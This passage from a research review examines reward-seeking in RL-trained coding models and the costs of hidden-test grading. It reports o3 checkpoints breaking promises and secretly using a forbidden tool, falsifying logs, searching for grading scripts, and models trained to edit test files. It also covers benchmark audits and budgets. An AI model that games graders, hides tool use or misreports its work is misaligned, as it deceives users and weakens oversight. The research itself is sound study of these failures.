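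To see whether beliefs about the grader also affect honesty, the researchers replaced the matters of style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
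|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint behaved very differently depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its 87% rate of breaking promises is close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty stopped it from breaking them, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

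In one transcript with the finishing reward, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the checkpoint gave up. The checkpoint makes the promise, then uses the tool without telling the user. In a second evaluation, Log Falsification, the difference was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

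Later checkpoints might be better at learning from documents, or might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the increase. But the increase was observed in a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

Another problem is that the model may recall one party's preferences but not the other's. In a transcript about quotation marks, the late checkpoint recalled what the grader preferred but not what the leadership preferred. A model that recalls only the grader's preference can side with the grader without having chosen between the two. If training made facts about graders easier to recall than facts about users, that would change the model, but not necessarily whose wishes it puts first.

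### Models trained to cheat, and searches for the grader

Redwood Research had trained two other models to hack coding tasks by rewarding any solution that passed, including solutions that edited the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python tasks. The average grader gap in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to hack than Kimi had.

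The documents in this experiment contain nothing about editing tests, so rewarding one kind of exploit seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. Preventing exploits during training should therefore reduce reward-seeking, but the o3 results suggest that this wouldn't eliminate it. OpenAI observed very little successful hacking during the part of training that the early and late checkpoints come from, yet reward-seeking increased between them. This is the best evidence so far that something other than rewarded exploits can produce reward-seeking, although undetected hacks could have contributed.

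The o3 checkpoints also opened or searched for a grading script in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. In one case, a hidden file named `grader.py` checked for a particular way of parsing text, and the model added that parsing code to a program that didn't need it. Both early and late checkpoints searched at non-trivial rates.

On the same kind of evaluation, the two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%, so some transcripts contained such an action without any written mention of the grader. A developer who checked only the written reasoning would underestimate how often a belief about the grader affected the outcome.

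### Reward pursuit, habit or a contractor's caution

In an online exchange with the researchers, one critic disputed that this reasoning is a problem, arguing that the definition of metagaming treats ordinary caution as a fault. A contractor with a vague brief, for example, will naturally wonder what the client will check before paying.

The critic's main objection is that the model cannot see where a scenario's boundary lies. Two developers may write nearly the same task, one wanting the model to ignore the scoring and the other wanting it to think hard about what counts as good work. To tell which is the case, the model has to reason about who wrote the prompt and why, which already counts as metagaming.

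The critic illustrates this with one of OpenAI's transcripts. The prompt shows the model a question and asks whether it is part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. The model wonders who wrote this and tries to remember which dataset it comes from. The critic found the question just as ambiguous and had to look up the dataset.

The researchers replied that they had included this transcript because the reasoning was messy and didn't fit neatly into aligned or misaligned. They agree that the concept is loose, and their original post says that metagaming is not harmful in itself. But they think some cases are clear, such as one where the model is told not to use code for a calculation and decides to comply because somebody might see the code run. The task never mentioned a monitor, and that reason for obeying would disappear if the model believed nobody was watching.

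The objection weakens the headline rates, because a figure such as 62.1% can include sensible guesses about acceptance criteria along with plans to deceive a test. It applies much less to the contrastive experiments, where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user or developer wants. A model that lies there because the grader rewards a finished task, despite knowing that the user wants honesty, is doing more than guessing at acceptance criteria.

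*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates metagaming from reward-seeking because either can occur without the other. A model can think about oversight and then ignore what the grader rewards, which is metagaming without reward-seeking. It can also follow grading preferences that the task states openly, which is reward-seeking without metagaming. Neither requires a hack. Hacks can also occur without either, since a model that always skips difficult tests may just have learned a trick, without any idea of a grader.

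The same critic suspects that many of the odd behaviours people notice in current models are reflexes of this kind. The test is whether a behaviour adapts to evidence. Claude Fable 5's stock phrases, for example, tend to persist even after a user has convinced it that they are annoying, whereas a model trying to please someone would change its approach. One of the researchers answered that the contrastive experiments do show this adaptation, because the late checkpoint of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed.

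The critic accepts that result but argues that models pursue reward when a task looks like a graded exercise and behave quite differently in ordinary work. The critic uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day for design discussions and coding and has never seen it cheat. The researcher replies that other users' experience is different, that models hack ordinary coding tasks fairly regularly, and that nobody claims they do it all the time. The two sides now disagree mainly about how often models hack outside graded settings, which neither can settle from personal experience.

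The critic observed that when Claude models were given a numerical score from a judge and asked to improve it, they fixated on the number and found solutions that met the letter of the criteria. When the critic removed the score and instead explained what was wanted by giving them the judge's rubric, the solutions were much closer to the intention. This agrees with the earlier suggestion to tell models the requirements but not how they will be checked. However, it is an anecdote about models that had already been trained, and the critic removed the score and added the explanation at the same time.

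Another participant suggested that the grader's complexity matters. If a policy can guess what a simple grader rewards, it will optimize hard for that. If the grader combines many criteria and the prompts resemble real work, guessing becomes harder, and doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well. This would be an argument for varied graders, but it assumes that the criteria together represent what users want. Xiaomi's policies, when uncertain about the tests, wrote code that would satisfy several possible tests at once.

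People who agree that a model pursues reward still disagree about why. It might want the reward for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining so that it can pursue something else later. One participant thought the toy environment suggested a simple desire for immediate reward, because a model with longer-term plans wouldn't reveal itself by taking such an obvious hint. The researcher pointed out that this version of o3 hadn't been through safety training, so it had never had a reason to hide such behaviour. That seems right, so the toy environment can't distinguish the two motives. Anthropic's conclusion that its model trained on hackable environments seeks reward only within an episode is based on other tests and may not apply to o3.

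### Nobody varied whether the grader was hidden

Why models think about graders is a separate question from whether hiding graders makes them do it more. None of these studies answers the second question, because none compared policies trained with hidden graders to policies trained with visible ones. The o3 studies compare checkpoints from one run, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of that run's environments kept their tests hidden. Reasoning about the grader might have grown just as fast in o3 if every test had been visible. The contrastive experiments change what a model believes about its grader, and Anthropic's intervention changes the model's internal states.

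Counting metagaming wouldn't settle this even with the right pair of policies. Under OpenAI's definition, reasoning about a hidden test usually counts as metagaming, while discussing a test that the task supplies doesn't. The policy with hidden tests could therefore have a higher metagaming rate just because its tests aren't supplied in the task.

The grader gap doesn't have this bias, because it measures behaviour on the same new tasks regardless of what the policy could read during training. A researcher could apply it to the three copies proposed earlier (tests visible, tests hidden, and tests hidden but fully described in the task). Each would need two further copies with opposite beliefs about the grader, so one coding style and one opposing party would take six fine-tuning runs.

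If hidden requirements teach a policy to prioritize the grader, the gap should be largest in the copy that had to guess those requirements. Small gaps in all three copies could reflect either caution like a contractor's or a verbal habit. Stating every requirement in the task should reduce the caution but not the habit.

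## What hidden grading costs to build

For each task, someone has to state every requirement that the hidden tests check, which should remove most of the need to guess. The tests also have to catch wrong solutions without failing right ones, and the environment has to stay free of leaks as policies get better at finding them. Some of this work has published prices, and audits of public benchmarks give an idea of how often it goes wrong.

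### Requirements missing from the task statement

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter unfair tasks out of the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500, which comes to about ten reviews per problem kept.

Many unfair tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description didn't mention.

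Unfair tests make models fail, so a sample of often-failed problems should contain a higher share of them than the whole benchmark does. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, but the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems.

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task, described in a bug report, is to show type hints in pylint's diagrams, for example `a : String`. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the report, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another task, the original pull request fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

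A hidden test like pylint's rewards policies for guessing what the grader expects. A programmer could give the function almost any name, so 1/m is close to zero and the prediction payoff, p − 1/m, is close to p. Nearly all the reward therefore goes to policies that can guess or remember the name.

One of GPT-5.2's transcripts contains this kind of guess. A task from the web framework Django requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, decided to implement it and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." No sandbox could have kept this information out, because the model had learned it before the task began. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible.

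Once someone notices the problem, adding the function's name to the pylint description takes one sentence. Rewriting the test to run the diagram tool on a small class and check the output for `a : String` takes more work but leaves the programmer free to choose a design.

### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the figure was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

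This audit started from the whole public set instead of the hardest problems, so its 30% isn't comparable with the earlier 59.4%. Neither review looked at tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some flawed ones. An independent reviewer who examined the full benchmark posted a lower estimate of 15–24%, but counted only tasks made unsolvable by ambiguity or narrow tests. OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

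The best models still pass 80.3% of the tasks. At most 72.6% are sound by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers', so the models must be passing some of the broken ones. Even if they pass every task with lenient tests, they must also be passing tasks that make up roughly 4 or 5% of the benchmark and have a misleading description, a missing requirement or an overly strict test.

A model can pass the tests by guessing what they check or by remembering the project. Some models may also have found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the commit history.

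OpenAI doesn't say what its reviews cost. If each took half an hour at $100 an hour, five reviews would cost $250 per task. Reviewing all 807,693 environments in *SWE-Universe* at that rate would cost about $200 million.

### Screening tasks with a judge model

*SWE-Universe*'s developers at Alibaba use an agent for part of this review. As *The Verification Horizon* describes, the agent explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It then decides whether the instructions are clear enough to solve the task and whether the tests match them. The Qwen Team compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The results below are for Qwen-Max with a majority vote over three runs:

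| Information given to the judge | Clear instructions, precision / recall | Tests match instructions, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task and tests only | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Also worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Also examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

With the reference fix, about a quarter of the tasks that the judge accepts as matching still have tests that don't match their instructions (a precision of about 75%). The judge also rejects about 13% of the tasks that do match (a recall of about 87%). It is very good at detecting vague instructions, but much worse at detecting the mismatches that reward guessing.

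Some mismatches are hard to see because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests require. In the last setting, the judge averaged 27 steps per run, and the Qwen Team does not report what this cost.

Filtering the training tasks with the judge improved an internal Qwen-Turbo model's scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but barely changed its score on SWE-bench Verified. The team presents these results as training curves without exact figures. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is also hard to interpret, since about 30% of that benchmark is broken. The team didn't measure whether the filtered policy reasoned less about its grader.

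Filtering also changes how a trainer should interpret failures. Poor-quality tasks were much more common among tasks that an earlier model never solved than among those it solved often. A task with a zero pass rate may therefore be unfair rather than hard, in which case more rollouts on it would waste computation.

### Tests that catch wrong programs

A clear task still gives bad rewards if its tests accept wrong solutions. Good tests are easiest to build for competition problems, because programmers have already published correct solutions that can be run to get the expected outputs.

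*HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write some small test inputs directly and to write programs that generate the rest. Some of the generated inputs are random, and others target likely mistakes. For example, a huge input can make a slow solution run out of time. The pipeline then runs up to eight human-written solutions to compute the outputs, and keeps the outputs only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. About a quarter of the problems have more than one correct answer, so GPT-4o also writes a checker that accepts equivalent outputs.

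Generating the tests costs an average of $0.23 per problem in model usage. The first version of the dataset had about 47,000 problems, 32,500 of them with generated tests. The current version has 26,600 problems, all with generated tests, which comes to about $6,000 at that rate.

The improvement is largest on hard problems. He et al. compared their tests with those in TACO, an older dataset, on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the hardest problems, only 17.8% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed the new tests. The new tests also accepted 95% of the correct programs, compared with 90% for TACO's.

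On programs written by people, however, the new tests were slightly worse at rejecting incorrect ones. Of the programs they accepted, 79.1% were correct, compared with 81.5% for TACO. As He and colleagues note, models write programs that work but are too slow more often than people do, and large inputs catch these. A generated suite is best at catching the kinds of mistakes its generator was designed to target.

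Better tests also helped in training. Qwen3-4B was trained twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with each set of tests. On 105 new problems, its first attempt succeeded 38.5% of the time before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the new tests, differences of one or two problems. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts rose more clearly, from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with the new tests.

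*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) uses a similar method but first has a model write a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's stated limits. Even with the best model, DeepSeek-R1, this and later checks discarded about 24% of the generated tests. The remaining tests caught 95.6% of a collection of wrong programs, while the original tests caught 89.3%.

Running all these tests on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so Ye and colleagues kept about 20 per problem, a fifth of the total. These still caught 94.7% of the wrong programs. But they chose the tests using model-written mistakes and evaluated them on mistakes produced the same way.

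One 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on several benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 57.9 after training with TACO's original tests, and to 59.4 after training with the generated tests instead. Training the same model on a dataset with very lenient tests lowered its average to 56.7. Its rewards quickly approached the maximum, which Ye and colleagues attribute to wrong programs passing the tests. This left little difference between rollouts for the model to learn from.

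### Wrong patches for repository tasks

Repository tasks usually come with a single reference fix, so a trainer can't compare several trusted solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead checks the tasks' test suites by having Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that are meant to be wrong but pass, then running the project's own tests on each one.

Of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 14 accepted at least one such patch. The first round of attacks succeeded on nine, and two more rounds, in which the model could use logs of its failures, succeeded on five more. The audit cost $6.04 in model usage, or about $0.12 per task. A second audit made one attempt on each of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a set of training environments. Sixteen tasks gave usable results, and the attack succeeded on four of them. That audit cost $8.29, or about $0.41 per task.

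The samples are small, and all 14 weak SWE-bench tasks came from two projects. The test run also confirms only that a patch passes, and whether the patch is wrong depends on the model that wrote it.

Rajan also looked at 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated as similarly difficult, models passed the 14 weak tasks about 14 percentage points more often than the other 35. Some of the passes on weak tasks may therefore be wrong solutions, but those tasks could also be easier in ways the ratings missed. The 95% confidence interval, from 11.8 to 16.5 points, is too narrow because all 134 submissions were scored on the same 49 tasks.

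Repairing a weak suite is harder than attacking it. When Rajan asked a model for additional tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. One test expected a function to decode text that it was supposed to encode. A judge model had approved many of these faulty tests because, without running them, it reasoned about what they would check. If a trainer had added them to the hidden suite, correct solutions would have lost their reward.

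Rajan therefore ran every new test on the reference fix first, discarded those that failed and asked for replacements. This repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60, or about $0.33 per task attempted. Without the replacements, only three would have counted as repaired. The figure of nine is provisional because the judge model decided whether the new tests would catch the wrong patches. Running the tests on those patches would show whether the figure is correct.

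A test can be unfair even if the reference fix passes it. The pylint reference fix passes the test that imports `get_annotation` because the fix uses that name. Detecting such a test requires a second correct solution or someone to compare the test with the task statement.

### Leaks, separate grading and upkeep

Tasks need a working environment whether or not their tests are hidden. *MEnvAgent* (2026) compares agents that build these environments automatically. They cost from about 0.05 to 1.35 per task, apparently in US dollars of model usage. The paper's own agent costs about 0.11 for a Python project when it uses the model Kimi-K2.

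Closing leaks has no comparable price per task. A script that cuts the repository's history can serve every task, but leftover build files differ between projects, and Xiaomi needed repeated rounds of attack and repair. The founder of a company that sells training environments told Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2026, "It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking."

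Running the grader in its own sandbox doesn't seem to have a published price either, but Rajan's R2E-Gym audit allows a rough estimate. Its roughly 35 test runs took 2.5 hours on one Apple computer, or about four minutes each including set-up. On a rented machine at an assumed $0.20 an hour, each run would cost about 1.3 cents.

Upkeep depends on how quickly policies improve. A suite that withstands one attacker may fail against the next, as the five extra tasks in Rajan's later rounds suggest. A trainer would have to repeat the attack with each stronger model, and at Rajan's prices an audit and a repair would cost about $0.45 per task. Behaviour monitors like the Qwen Team's also need regular updates.

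### What the market charges

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories about prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Sellers have a reason to quote high figures, but a researcher at one of the newer AI laboratories, which buy such tasks, gave the same range.

These prices cover the whole task, so they don't show how much hidden grading adds. Buyers pay partly for difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, because a task it never solves might be impossible. If the model never solves a task, another person may have to solve it without seeing the answer to prove it's possible.

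Environments that many tasks can share cost more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A coding environment often holds only one task. Exclusive rights raise the price four to five times. Exclusivity matters for hidden tests because a task sold to several laboratories has more chances to leak.

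The best-known estimate of computing costs comes from a vendor. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, write for Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks. They assume 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens per rollout and $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per training run.

If a developer uses the task in five runs, the computation costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues conclude that laboratories should spend a few thousand dollars on each task to avoid wasting that computation. This is also an argument for buying their product. Barber and Denain repeat the $2,400 figure but credit it to Mechanize, so it isn't an independent estimate.

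The result depends heavily on the token price. Mechanize uses the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, arguing that a developer could sell the same computation, which brings the cost of a rollout to $7.50. In an online discussion, a researcher outside the company estimated that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1, which would put the same 320 rollouts at $32 to $320. Both estimates are rough, but the researcher's is not tied to a product.

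### A budget for one repository task

The following budget is for one Python repair task that a developer uses in five training runs of 64 rollouts each. It compares visible tests with two versions of hidden grading, one that uses only models for the checks and one that adds engineers.

| Item | Visible tests | Hidden tests, automated checks | Hidden tests, engineers as well | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
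| Build the environment | $0.11 | $0.11 | $0.11 | *MEnvAgent* |
| Compare the statement with the tests | – | $1.00 | $201.00 | Assumed |
| Attack and repair the tests | – | $0.45 | $100.45 | Rajan; engineer's time assumed |
| Search for leaks | – | $1.00 | $51.00 | Assumed |
| Grade 320 rollouts separately | – | $4.27 | $4.27 | Rajan's timing; machine price assumed |
| Attack and repair again before each later run | – | $1.80 | $101.80 | Rajan's prices; engineer's time assumed |
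| Total before training computation | $0.11 | $8.63 | $458.63 | |

The budget assumes that engineers cost $100 an hour. Two engineers spend an hour each on the statement, and one spends an hour on the tests, half an hour on leaks and another hour on later repairs. The budget charges the full cost of each test run to hidden grading, although visible tests also have to run, and it assumes that every task needs a repair. It leaves out the cost of writing a task from scratch. It also leaves out any learning lost because the policy can't debug against the tests, a restriction that lowered scores in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

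Almost all of the $459 pays for engineers, so the estimate changes nearly in proportion to their hours. It falls within the market range of $200 to $2,000, though that range also covers other work. The engineers' version adds about 19% to Mechanize's $2,400 for computation. If computation costs $32 to $320, the lower estimate, the engineers' version costs more than the training itself, and the automated checks add 3% to 27%.

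Whether the engineers are worth their cost depends on how much computation they save. Suppose 30% of unchecked tasks are broken, as in SWE-bench Pro, and all the computation spent on those tasks is wasted. If computation costs $2,400 per task, the expected waste is $720 per task, so the engineers pay for themselves if they prevent about 64% of it. At $320 per task, the expected waste is $96, which could justify the automated checks but not the engineers. A broken task can also do harm beyond wasted computation, because it may teach the policy to cheat or to guess what its grader rewards.

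A trainer could save money by sending engineers only the tasks that look suspicious. OpenAI's filter flagged 39% of SWE-bench Pro. If models checked every task and engineers checked only the flagged ones, the average cost would fall from $459 to about $185 per task. The saving depends on the filter missing few unfair tasks, and the Qwen Team's judge still misses mismatched tests.
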